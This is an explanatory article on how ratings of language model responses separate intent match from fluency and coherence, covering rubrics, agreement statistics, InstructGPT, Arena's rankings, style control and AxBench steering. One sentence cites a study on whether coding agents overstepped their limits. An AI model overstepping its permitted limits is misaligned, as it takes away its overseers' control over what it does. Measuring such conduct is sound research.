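# How evaluation metrics for language model outputs distinguish matching the user's intent from fluency and coherence

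## What is rated and how ratings become a score

An open-ended request to a language model has no answer key, so researchers and companies have people or a second language model read and score the responses. Some evaluations collect one verdict on the whole response, while others score its qualities separately, because a response can read well and still be useless to the person who asked for it.

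For example, an employee at a payroll software firm might ask a language model to write a competitor analysis for the firm's business clients, covering three named rivals. The employee wants to help the clients compare products before their upcoming contract renewals, but the prompt doesn't mention the renewals.

Response X is a polished strategy memo for the firm's own sales managers. It sets out where each rival is weak and how to take its customers, so the employee cannot send it to a client at all. Response Y is a plain comparison for clients, with features and prices. Some of its sentences are clumsy, one section comes too early, and it omits the cost of switching supplier, which a client about to renew would want to know. A rater scores both from 1 (worst) to 5 (best):

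| | Intent match | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Response Y | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The example is hypothetical, but real rating instructions cover responses like X. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned their human rater that a response can be "beautifully written but off-topic".

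### The qualities

Fluency here means grammatical, natural wording. A rater judges it sentence by sentence, without considering the request. Coherence is how well the parts of a response fit together and follow from one another. Intent match is how fully the response does what the user wanted, including purposes the prompt doesn't state.

A short text from *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between coherence and fluency. It says that Josh wants a tablet but cannot choose a brand, that Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple and a Samsung would be cheaper, and that Josh will call Brian after work. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 damage such texts in one quality at a time. If the first and last sentences are swapped, the story starts at its end, so coherence falls, but each sentence is still good English,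 so fluency does not. If the order is kept but a sentence becomes "Better than Apple are other brands, according to Brian", fluency falls instead. If the text is changed to say that Brian recommends Apple, it reads as smoothly as before but misreports what he said.

Papers use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) quotes three papers that all report "fluency". One doesn't define it, one defines it as grammatical correctness, and one defines it as grammar together with sound logic. An earlier survey found more than 200 names for what its compilers reduced to 71 distinct qualities. Anand and colleagues include coherence in their fluency scale, so Y would get a single score instead of a separate 3 and 4. Readers can't safely compare fluency scores from two papers without first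 checking what the raters were asked.

Instruction following is related to intent match but narrower. It measures how far a response does what the prompt explicitly says. Y covers the three rivals and is written for clients, so it could earn full marks for instruction following but only a 3 for intent match, because the prompt never mentioned the renewals. X ignores the stated audience and loses marks on both.

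Peng (2026), in *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, used separate scales for task completion, obedience to stated constraints, and "goal alignment", which covered the user's actual purpose. Peng's rubric (the written rules for what earns each score) reserves a 5 on goal alignment for a response whose audience, purpose, depth and format all match. A response that completes the task but points in the wrong direction gets a 3, and one that misses the purpose completely gets a 1. A lenient rater might give X a 3 on that wording. X gets a 1 in the table on the assumption that a memo no client may see has missed the purpose completely.

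In its ordinary sense, relevance means being on topic, and X is on topic throughout. Some rubrics define relevance more broadly. Anand and colleagues, for example, include the requested genre and any explicit instructions, which brings their relevance scale close to instruction following.

Helpfulness is an even broader criterion. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built to carry out requests. OpenAI told its raters that a helpful response follows the user's intention and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if the user worded it badly. Its list of helpful behaviours also included writing clearly and not rambling. A helpfulness score of this kind therefore combines intent match with prose quality, and readers cannot tell from a low score alone which was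 at fault.

Factual accuracy is whether the statements in a response are true. Y might suit the clients perfectly but misquote a rival's price. Ouyang and colleagues count truthfulness among a user's implicit intentions, which is reasonable because hardly anyone wants false information, but their rating instructions list it under a separate heading. There is a good practical reason to score the two separately, since a rater needs different evidence to check a price than to judge whether a response suits its audience.

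### What a rater has to see

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation, sorts qualities by whether the rater judges the response on its own, against the input, or against something outside the system. Raters can judge fluency and coherence from the response alone, but they also need the prompt to judge instruction following. To judge factual accuracy, they need a source of knowledge about the world, as the copy of the form in *JUDGEBERT* (2025) specifies. To judge whether a response matches the user's intent, they need the user, or at least a reliable account of what the user was trying to do.

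Belz and colleagues add that the question raters are asked determines what an evaluation measures, regardless of what else they are shown. In one experiment, raters saw the input and a competing output alongside each text, but they were asked only whether a native speaker could have produced the text, so the question concerned the text alone. The extra material may still have swayed their answers, which is a reason to show fluency raters only the response.

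Rating intent match presents the opposite difficulty, because the rater usually lacks the necessary information. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rate responses to prompts that other people had written, and they acknowledge that a contractor could misjudge what the user wanted. The intent was labeled unclear in 7.9% of test prompts. Peng's short prompts, of 5 to 15 words, stated no purpose, so Peng told the judge to infer the most likely one, for instance that a business executive probably wants analysis to act on and not a general overview. A score of 5 therefore means that the response matched the judge's guess. In the payroll case, a rater with only the prompt would notice that X addresses the wrong audience, but wouldn't know about the renewals and might well give Y a 5.

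### Rating formats and raters

A rater using a numbered scale picks a point, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and a careful rubric describes each point. One of the fluency scales that Hu and colleagues tested runs from 1 for meaningless fragments to 5 for entirely fluent text, with 4 for text that has small, harmless errors.

In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two responses or declares a tie. The rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 3 means, but the result is only relative, so one response can win even if both are memos written for the wrong readers.

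A yes/no item is a question such as "Is this analysis written for clients?", which X fails and Y passes. Several such items make a checklist. Raters can also highlight the errors in a text, and the score is then based on the number of errors. Belz and colleagues cite Popović (2020), who had annotators mark the parts of a translation whose meaning differed from the original. Counting errors suits a quality like spelling, where a perfect text has none. Fluency has no such maximum, because a writer can often improve an error-free sentence.

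One evaluation can use several formats. In the InstructGPT work, raters scored the quality of each response from 1 to 7, answered yes/no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or contained violent content, and then ranked all the responses to the prompt. For training, they ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

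The 1-to-7 mark is an overall score, meaning the rater weighs the response's qualities and gives a single judgement of the whole. For a composite score, the rater scores several criteria separately, each covering one quality such as fluency, and the evaluator combines the results into one number, usually their average. X averages 3.67 and Y averages 3.33, so X ranks higher even though it is a memo that no client may see. Other formulas, such as a harmonic mean or a pass mark on intent match, would reverse the order.

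In any of these formats, the rater may be a model judge, which is a language model prompted to score or compare model responses. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences. Fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 used model judges. In 2025, 46% used them and 43% used human evaluation. Only 254 of the 679 papers that used a model judge compared its judgements with human judgements.

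Anand and colleagues compared a model's judgments with a person's. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged pairs of responses on relevance and fluency. They showed it each pair in both orders in case it favoured whichever came first. One of the researchers then scored 60 pairs on the same two qualities without knowing which system wrote each response. In all six comparisons between systems, the researcher and the model preferred the same one. Because the study had only one human rater, it could not show how far two people would have agreed.

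### Agreement

Agreement is how often raters give the same score, so it measures only consistency. Two raters who both gave a response a 5 for intent match because it reads well would agree perfectly, even though they were judging its fluency.

The simplest measure of agreement between raters is the percentage of comparisons on which they agree. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group 77.3% of the time. The baseline for these figures is 50%, because two people choosing at random between each pair of responses would agree about half the time.

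Kappa is a statistic that removes the agreement luck would produce:

kappa = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the proportion of items on which the raters agree, and P(E) is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, applied kappa to judges who scored the fluency of translations on a five-point scale. Two judges gave the same sentence the same score 40% of the time. Because there were five possible scores, the researchers set chance agreement at one fifth, which gives a kappa of (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25. By a common convention, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", those up to 0.60 "moderate" and those up to 0.80 "substantial".

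The correction for chance agreement can be large for model judges too. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compares 21 of them with reference judgements on MT-Bench, a benchmark for chat models. Raw agreement exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the reference 84.9% of the time and had a kappa of 0.511. Those two figures imply chance agreement of about 69%, well above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

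Plain kappa is poorly suited to an ordered scale because it counts a 4 against a 5 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes disagreements according to the distance between the scores. On a five-point scale, a four-point gap gets the full penalty, while a one-point gap gets a quarter of it under linear weights and a sixteenth under quadratic weights. Weighted kappa is then 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance.

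*ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of how serious language models' errors are, reports both versions for two model judges on a nine-level scale. The second judge often failed to return a score, and for one small model only 95 of 4,000 responses had scores from both judges. An agreement figure covers only the items that both raters scored, and those may not be typical.

A different problem arises when nearly all the scores are the same. Cohen's kappa, as commonly used, estimates P(E) from how often each rater gives each score. For each score, the share of items to which one rater gave it is multiplied by the share to which the other did, and the products are added. Suppose two raters score the fluency of 100 good responses. Each gives ninety-five 5s and five 4s, but they give their 4s to different responses, so they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and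 kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If the evaluator instead set chance agreement at one fifth, as Callison-Burch and colleagues did, the same ratings would give a kappa of 0.875. Readers therefore need to know how chance agreement was estimated to interpret a kappa.

Even weighted kappa can be low when raters mostly agree, if their ratings fall in a narrow range. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal text, ratings for the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet both weighted kappas were −0.11. On another measure in the same study, where the values were well spread, they were 0.91 and 0.85.

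Ratings of current models tend to crowd at the top of the scale, which is called a ceiling effect. Even for the short prompts in Peng's experiment, the median score for goal alignment was 5 out of 5.

Researchers have dealt with this problem in different ways. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits Cohen's kappa and reports the raw percentage with two substitutes, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK calculates chance agreement as if every label were equally likely, while AC1's estimate of chance agreement falls as more of the ratings share the same label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports the raw percentage with kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that works for any number of raters.

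Papers also disagree about what a low kappa means. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares model judges with people on whether coding agents overstepped their limits. After an inspection of the judges' reasoning, it attributes most of its negative kappas to the rarity of violations. In *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), two sets of labels agreed on 95.1% of cases, but about 96% of the labels in each set fell into one category. The paper instead treats the resulting kappa of 0.29 as less misleading than the 95.1% agreement.

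The low number describes the sample fairly but is misleading about the raters. When almost every response deserves a 5, there are too few weak responses to show whether the raters would recognise one. Adding more weak responses solves this.

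## The case for a single overall judgement

A rater who had to choose between the two payroll responses would almost certainly pick Y, because the employee can't send X to a client. Yet X had the higher average score, because intent match made up only a third of it. The case for a single overall judgement is that people who use a response weigh everything about it together rather than by formula, and one serious fault can outweigh any number of merits.

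How much each quality matters also depends on the request. Someone who wants a wedding toast cares a lot about the wording, while someone who wants a list of tax deadlines will put up with clumsy sentences as long as the dates are right. An evaluator who averages separate scores must choose weights in advance and will usually apply the same ones to both requests. A rater giving an overall score can adjust the weights each time, as a user would. The rater can also penalise a fault that nobody thought to put on a scale, such as a client report that reveals the firm's confidential discounts.

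Overall judgements also take little effort to collect. One ranking of several outputs gives many pairwise comparisons, and the rater doesn't have to learn what earns a 3 on each of several scales. Callison-Burch and colleagues also favoured ranking in their 2007 translation study.

### InstructGPT

OpenAI relied on overall judgements to train and test InstructGPT. It took the test prompts from its customers, leaving out any customer whose prompts it had used in training. The contractors who rated the responses had to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and they skipped prompts where the task was very unclear. OpenAI's main measure was how often the contractors preferred one model's responses to another's.

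To assess instruction following, OpenAI used yes/no questions about whether a response had failed to follow the instruction and whether it had met any constraint in the prompt, such as a limit of two paragraphs.

The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model OpenAI had built it from, 85% of the time. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 worked examples to get it to follow instructions, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

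The yes/no answers suggest that smoother prose wasn't the only reason. InstructGPT attempted the right task and met explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. On tasks where every fact should have come from the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The 85% figure doesn't show how much each improvement contributed.

Overall preferences also let OpenAI compare models on requests that have no standard test. A person can say which of two lists of ideas is better, for example, without an answer key. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. They attribute this partly to such collections favouring tasks with answers a computer can easily check, such as classification. Classification and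 question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The contractors were fairly consistent. Those who produced the training data agreed with one another about as often as researchers had in an earlier project on summaries. A separate group agreed slightly more often, even though it hadn't taken the screening test that OpenAI used to select the first group, so the screening doesn't explain the agreement. The second group also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. Even so, two contractors disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons.

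The work also shows that an overall judgement still depends partly on chosen weights. A helpful response can be untruthful or harmful, so OpenAI had to tell the contractors which qualities to put first. It chose helpfulness when they were producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same contractor could therefore rank the same two responses differently at the two stages.

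A more serious weakness, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, is that the contractors were guessing what other people wanted. They could agree with one another and still all be wrong. OpenAI stopped asking contractors whether a response was potentially harmful because answering took too much speculation about how people would use the response. Judging whether a response matches the user's intent takes the same kind of speculation whenever a prompt leaves out its purpose.

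### From votes to a ranking

Pairwise votes don't produce a ranking by themselves, especially when some pairs of models have never met. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the difference in strength from the share of wins:

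β_A − β_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

For example, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time, so it was stronger by ln(0.85 / 0.15), or 1.73. It beat GPT-3 with worked examples 71% of the time, a difference of ln(0.71 / 0.29), or 0.90. The worked examples therefore added about 0.84 to GPT-3's strength, so GPT-3 with examples should beat GPT-3 without them about 70% of the time, a prediction that needs no direct votes between the two. With many models and thousands of votes, a computer finds the set of strengths that best fits all the votes.

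The strengths are only relative, since adding 10 to all of them would leave every prediction unchanged. The formula also gives each model a single strength for all requests, so it can't represent a model that wins on poems but loses on contracts unless the evaluator calculates separate rankings for the two.

OpenAI used the same formula in training. It used the contractors' rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict each response's strength, and then trained InstructGPT to produce responses with high predicted strengths. If polish had swayed the contractors' choices, InstructGPT would have learned to write more polished responses.

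### The Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a company that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It runs a public ranking based on overall votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a user enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes before learning which models they were. Votes cast when the user already knows the names don't count towards the ranking.

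On Arena, the person who wrote the prompt also votes on the responses, which largely removes the weakness in the InstructGPT work. The payroll employee would know about the renewals and could vote for a response that covered the cost of switching supplier. But the employee would vote before any client had read the comparison, and might not yet have noticed what was wrong with it.

Arena has to do a good deal of work on the votes before it can use them. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records how the company filters and adjusts the votes:

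- It limits how often very common prompts can count, which removes about 10% of votes.
- It discards conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was responding. These account for less than 4% of votes.
- Since September 2025, it has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary.
- It gives less weight to pairings that occur often, so that new models with few votes get a fair comparison.

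In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. These votes come partway through a conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests, so they are probably closer to real use. They also showed two new biases, towards the response on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the voter had just been talking to. Arena estimates the size of both and corrects for them.

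The differences at the top of the ranking are small. In Arena's text ranking for 23–29 November 2026, published in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points, plus or minus 10, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came tenth with 1501. Arena uses the scale of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 26-point lead means winning about 54% of the time. The order also depends on what users ask for. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth for text but first for building web pages, although the two rankings used different settings of the model.

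Researchers at MIT and IBM tested how much these rankings depend on individual votes. They removed just two of 57,477 Arena votes and a different model came first, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both votes, the leader, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a model ranked below 40th. The new leader was another version of GPT-4, so the test mainly shows that the top two were practically tied. This is a good reason to ignore small gaps between neighbouring models, but not to doubt large ones.

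On MT-Bench, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.74%, to change the leader. They attribute MT-Bench's greater stability to its 80 carefully designed questions and its expert raters. An evaluator who wants a stable ranking may therefore have to give up some of the variety that comes from letting anyone ask anything.

Arena also sells evaluations to AI companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. A company can test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena and see the results privately. If it then releases the version with the highest score, that score may be partly due to luck. Arena therefore marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes don't help if the company chose the version because its style appeals to voters, since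 the style will appeal to the new voters too.

### Whether polish wins votes

The main objection to overall judgements is that a rater may reward a response for sounding good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found this problem while studying a cheap way of building chatbots in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained models much weaker than OpenAI's ChatGPT on up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from ChatGPT conversations, many of which users had posted online.

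The researchers then showed 71 crowd workers pairs of responses to 255 prompts, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model, without saying which was which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

Tests of factual knowledge gave a very different picture. The researchers used Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers:

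| Model | Score before imitation training | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model (7 billion parameters) | 17 | 10 |
| Larger model (13 billion parameters) | 20 | 15 |
| ChatGPT, for comparison | 31 | – |

Both imitation models answered fewer questions correctly after the training than before it, but their style became almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the weaker model also did so 13% of the time before the training and 81% after it. For comparison, a second response from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The training also raised the share of responses with an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%.

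In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained the difference between two methods of training AI systems. Their answers had the same layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's was mostly right and the imitation model's was completely wrong. A crowd worker without technical training would have had little chance of telling them apart. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers miss errors in confident, well-organised answers unless they have expertise or plenty of time. Other experiments have found that assertive wording alone can sway raters.

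The study is strong evidence that polished writing can hide factual errors, but weaker evidence about whether responses match the user's intent. The crowd workers didn't rate answers to Natural Questions, so the two results come from different prompts, and the workers may have been right about many of the responses they saw. Gudibande and colleagues also report that the original models often failed to follow instructions while the imitation models stayed on task, so part of the high rating was deserved.

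Missed intent is also easier to spot than a false statement, at least when the prompt shows what the user wanted. A crowd worker can't check a claim about AI training without studying the subject, but anyone who reads the payroll prompt can see that a memo to sales managers is for the wrong audience. The danger is greater when the prompt leaves out the user's purpose, because the rater then has little to judge except the writing.

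### Controlling for style

The team behind Arena responded to the objection by trying to measure the effect of style and subtract it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula, one each for length, headings, bold text and lists:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z measures how much the two responses differ in one of these features, and each γ is that feature's effect on votes. The calculation estimates the γs and βs together from the same votes. If longer responses tend to win whichever model wrote them, the length term accounts for that advantage, and β better reflects how the model would do against an opponent whose responses were the same length.

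For length, z starts as the difference between the two responses divided by their total:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length gives 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20 tokens. Both pairs differ by 20 tokens, but a reader is much more likely to notice the difference in the second. LMSYS then puts all four features on a common scale to compare their effects.

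Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249. Lists came next at 0.031, then headings at 0.024 and bold text at 0.019. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, a response one standard deviation longer than an equally good opponent would win about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long responses tend to contain more lists and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

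Several models moved a long way once LMSYS had controlled for all four features. The table gives their ranks for all prompts and for a subset of hard prompts:

| Model | All prompts: before | All prompts: after | Hard prompts: before | Hard prompts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
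| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The two models that fell furthest, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, were smaller versions of other models in the ranking. That fits the imitation study, in which weak models picked up a stronger model's style but not what it knew. The top model stayed first, so style did not account for the whole ranking.

Arena has continued to use the method. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which describes the company's public ranking code, includes the version with style terms. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the controls to emojis and emotional tone because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones. But in August 2025, Arena went back to the plain Bradley-Terry formula for its ranking of search tools, after noticing that style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

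Style control can't fully separate polish from substance, as LMSYS acknowledges. The votes come from ordinary use, not an experiment, so they don't show whether a long response won because of its length or because it contained more of what the user needed. When a model explains its reasoning step by step, for example, the answer gets longer and may also get better. Subtracting the effect of length would then remove some credit for quality. In the payroll case, a section on the cost of switching supplier would make Y both longer and more useful. The controls for tone have a similar problem because, as Arena notes, positive responses may also tend to be better.

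The method can also remove only the effects of the four features it counts, which don't include graceful sentences, a confident manner or a clear line of argument. If X and Y were equally long and had the same number of headings, lists and bold phrases, every z would be zero and style control would not reduce the advantage X gets from its better prose.

LMSYS planned to run randomised trials, which would be a better test. An evaluator could show each user either a plain or a polished version of the same content, chosen at random. Any difference in votes would then be due to the polish.

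### Expert judges and stated reasons

Gudibande and colleagues recommend harder prompts and raters who know the subject. OpenAI took a similar approach in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. *GDPval* based its tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and compared the models' finished work with that of experts. It found that the best models of the time were approaching the experts in quality. An accountant is much more likely than a crowd worker to notice that a well-presented spreadsheet is wrong, and has a better idea of what a client would want from it.

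GDPval also found that models did better when they had more context about the task. A model can't act on a purpose it hasn't been given, so a low overall score may partly reflect a vague request rather than poor work.

An expert's preference still doesn't reveal the reason behind it, but evaluators can simply ask. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking of voice assistants run by the data company Scale AI. Users listen to two spoken replies in the middle of a real conversation and choose the better one. They then say what was wrong with the other by ticking one or more of three boxes: the assistant misheard them, the content was insufficient, or the reply sounded worse.

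Voters' answers reveal differences between models that an overall score would hide. Their complaints about Qwen 3 Omni were almost entirely about how it sounded. For GPT Realtime 1.5, the most common complaint, at 51%, was that it had misunderstood the user. Misunderstandings dominated voters' reasons in the early turns of a conversation, and poor content became more important after the tenth.

This approach is as quick as a single vote and gives developers some idea of what to fix. However, the reasons don't affect the score, so a model's score drops just as much when it loses for sounding dull as when it loses for answering the wrong question. People may also choose on instinct and find a reason afterwards, so a voter who liked a response for its pleasant tone might tick the box for content.

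Arena has started to look at what users do as well as how they vote. Its Agent Arena ranking, launched in June 2026 for models that carry out tasks with software tools, uses signals such as whether users download the files a model makes, ask it to try again or correct it. A correction is often a sign that the model missed what the user wanted, however well it wrote. Such signals need to be used carefully. Until September 2026, Arena's "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit.

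## The case for a separate scale for each quality

Voters in Scale AI's voice ranking explain why a reply lost, but their reasons don't affect the score. An evaluator can instead ask raters to score each quality on its own scale, and then publish all the scores.

The main advantage of separate scales is that they show a developer what to fix. For the payroll responses, the averages are similar, 3.67 for X and 3.33 for Y, and don't identify what is wrong with either one. The separate scores show that X needs different content for a different reader, while Y mostly needs editing.

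Separate scores also show when a system has improved on one quality at the expense of another. If a new version of a model gains a point for intent match and loses a point for fluency, the average of the two scores stays the same. A preference vote between the old and new versions might also end in a tie, and the developer could wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

People weigh qualities differently for a wedding toast and a list of tax deadlines, which was part of the case for overall judgements. Separate scores allow for this too, because readers can weigh them afterwards. A bank that sends out model-written letters unedited might insist on high fluency, while the payroll employee, who will edit the draft anyway, would look at intent match first. Both could use the same ratings. A single vote already includes the voter's own weights, which readers can't remove later.

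### How the scales are built

To build a scale, an evaluator chooses a quality, writes the question that raters will answer and describes what earns each score. The best-known set of scales comes from *SummEval* (2021), for which Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues asked raters to score machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Two were coherence and fluency, in much the same senses as here. The others were consistency (whether the article supports the facts in the summary) and relevance (whether the summary selects the article's important content).

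A summary that credits one minister's speech to another might score 1 for consistency and 5 for each of the three other qualities. Its average would be 4, high enough to hide the factual error.

The four criteria suit summaries because every rater knows what the task is, but they don't cover an individual reader's purpose. A summary could earn a 5 for relevance and still leave out the one paragraph its reader needed.

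Open-ended requests vary too much for four fixed criteria. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 skills under logical thinking, background knowledge, problem handling and user alignment. Raters score a response only on the three skills that matter most for its prompt, so they judge a proof and a bedtime story on different skills. On these scales, the open models of the time were well behind commercial ones in logic and background knowledge. In the imitation study, crowd workers giving overall votes had largely missed a similar gap.

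Each score on a scale also needs a single, clear meaning. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether model judges favour particular models' responses, used a five-point scale for completeness. Raters chose the middle score when a response had about half the necessary information, but also when they couldn't tell how much was necessary. A separate "can't tell" option would distinguish the two cases, which matters most for prompts that leave out the user's purpose.

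### AxBench

Trades between qualities are easiest to study when a researcher can turn one quality up and watch what happens to the others. Activation steering makes this possible. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A typical steering method adds a direction associated with a concept to these numbers:

steered activation = original activation + α × direction

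If the direction corresponds to baseball, the model brings baseball into its responses even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A larger α makes the concept more prominent, but it also pushes the activations further from their normal range, and eventually the text becomes incoherent.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares steering methods with simpler alternatives, such as asking for the concept in the prompt. The models respond to ordinary instructions, and a model judge scores each response 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for instruction following and for fluency. Here is how the scores might look if the concept were baseball and the instruction were to write a poem:

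| Hypothetical response | Concept | Instruction following | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A graceful poem about the sea | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A clear summary of baseball's rules | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A baseball poem that gets stuck repeating half a line | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A graceful poem about a baseball game | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Without the fluency score, the broken poem would tie with the good one. Strong steering often produces this kind of failure, so a benchmark that scored only the concept and the instruction would reward methods for setting the steering strength α too high.

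Wu and colleagues gave the judge a separate prompt for each score because a single joint prompt had not worked. With a joint prompt, one score can easily influence the others. A judge that has just scored a response for how strongly it features the concept of baseball may mark it down for straying from the instruction, or excuse its clumsy wording because the concept is so clear. The fluency prompt also tells the judge to ignore coherence.

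AxBench combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of them is zero, so only the last response in the table gets any credit. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) reports that three models averaged between 0.15 and 0.17 out of 2 on the benchmark without steering. These scores were low because the concept was missing, but a reader who saw only the averages might think the models couldn't write.

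*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against a small set of human ratings, with five people rating 30 responses each. The raters' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's scores. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, but neither correlation is high. Both are also imprecise. For a single rater and 30 responses, a correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value from about 0.28 to 0.78, although using five raters should narrow that range.

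Later studies have made better checks. Xenos and colleagues asked 23 people to rate 296 responses. The raters scored fluency before they saw the instruction or the concept, so neither could influence that score. Their ratings put the steering methods in the same order as the judge's.

*From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested whether a judge's scales measure different things. The study steered models towards using analogies, and its judge scored the responses for analogy quality, fluency and instruction following. Fifteen people then scored analogy quality alone. Their scores correlated twice as strongly with the judge's analogy scores as with its scores for fluency or instruction following. If the judge had based all three scores on one general impression, the correlations would have been much the same. The test was fairly easy, however, because the responses included literal ones, which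 people rated far below the rest (1.32 on average, compared with 3.80 for responses prompted to use an analogy).

Later researchers can also use separate scores to answer new questions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reused AxBench's ratings to study sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features. Autoencoders had steered poorly in AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features had the wrong labels, so that a feature labelled "baseball" might not represent baseball. They checked their new labels with the concept score alone, because the combined score also depends on how well the model writes. With better labels, and a steering strength chosen for each feature, the autoencoders came close to a standard fine-tuning method but still did worse than prompting.

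Unlike most evaluations, AxBench gives the judge an exact statement of what the developer intended, so the concept score in effect measures how well a response matches the developer's intent. The user's intent is measured much less well. On the version of the instruction scale that Yang and colleagues use, a response gets 0 if it is unrelated to the instruction, 1 if only minimally or indirectly related, and 2 if clearly and directly related. This is closer to measuring relevance than instruction following. The payroll memo for sales managers is directly related to a request for a competitor analysis, so it could get a 2 despite ignoring the stated audience.

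### More scales, and what they revealed

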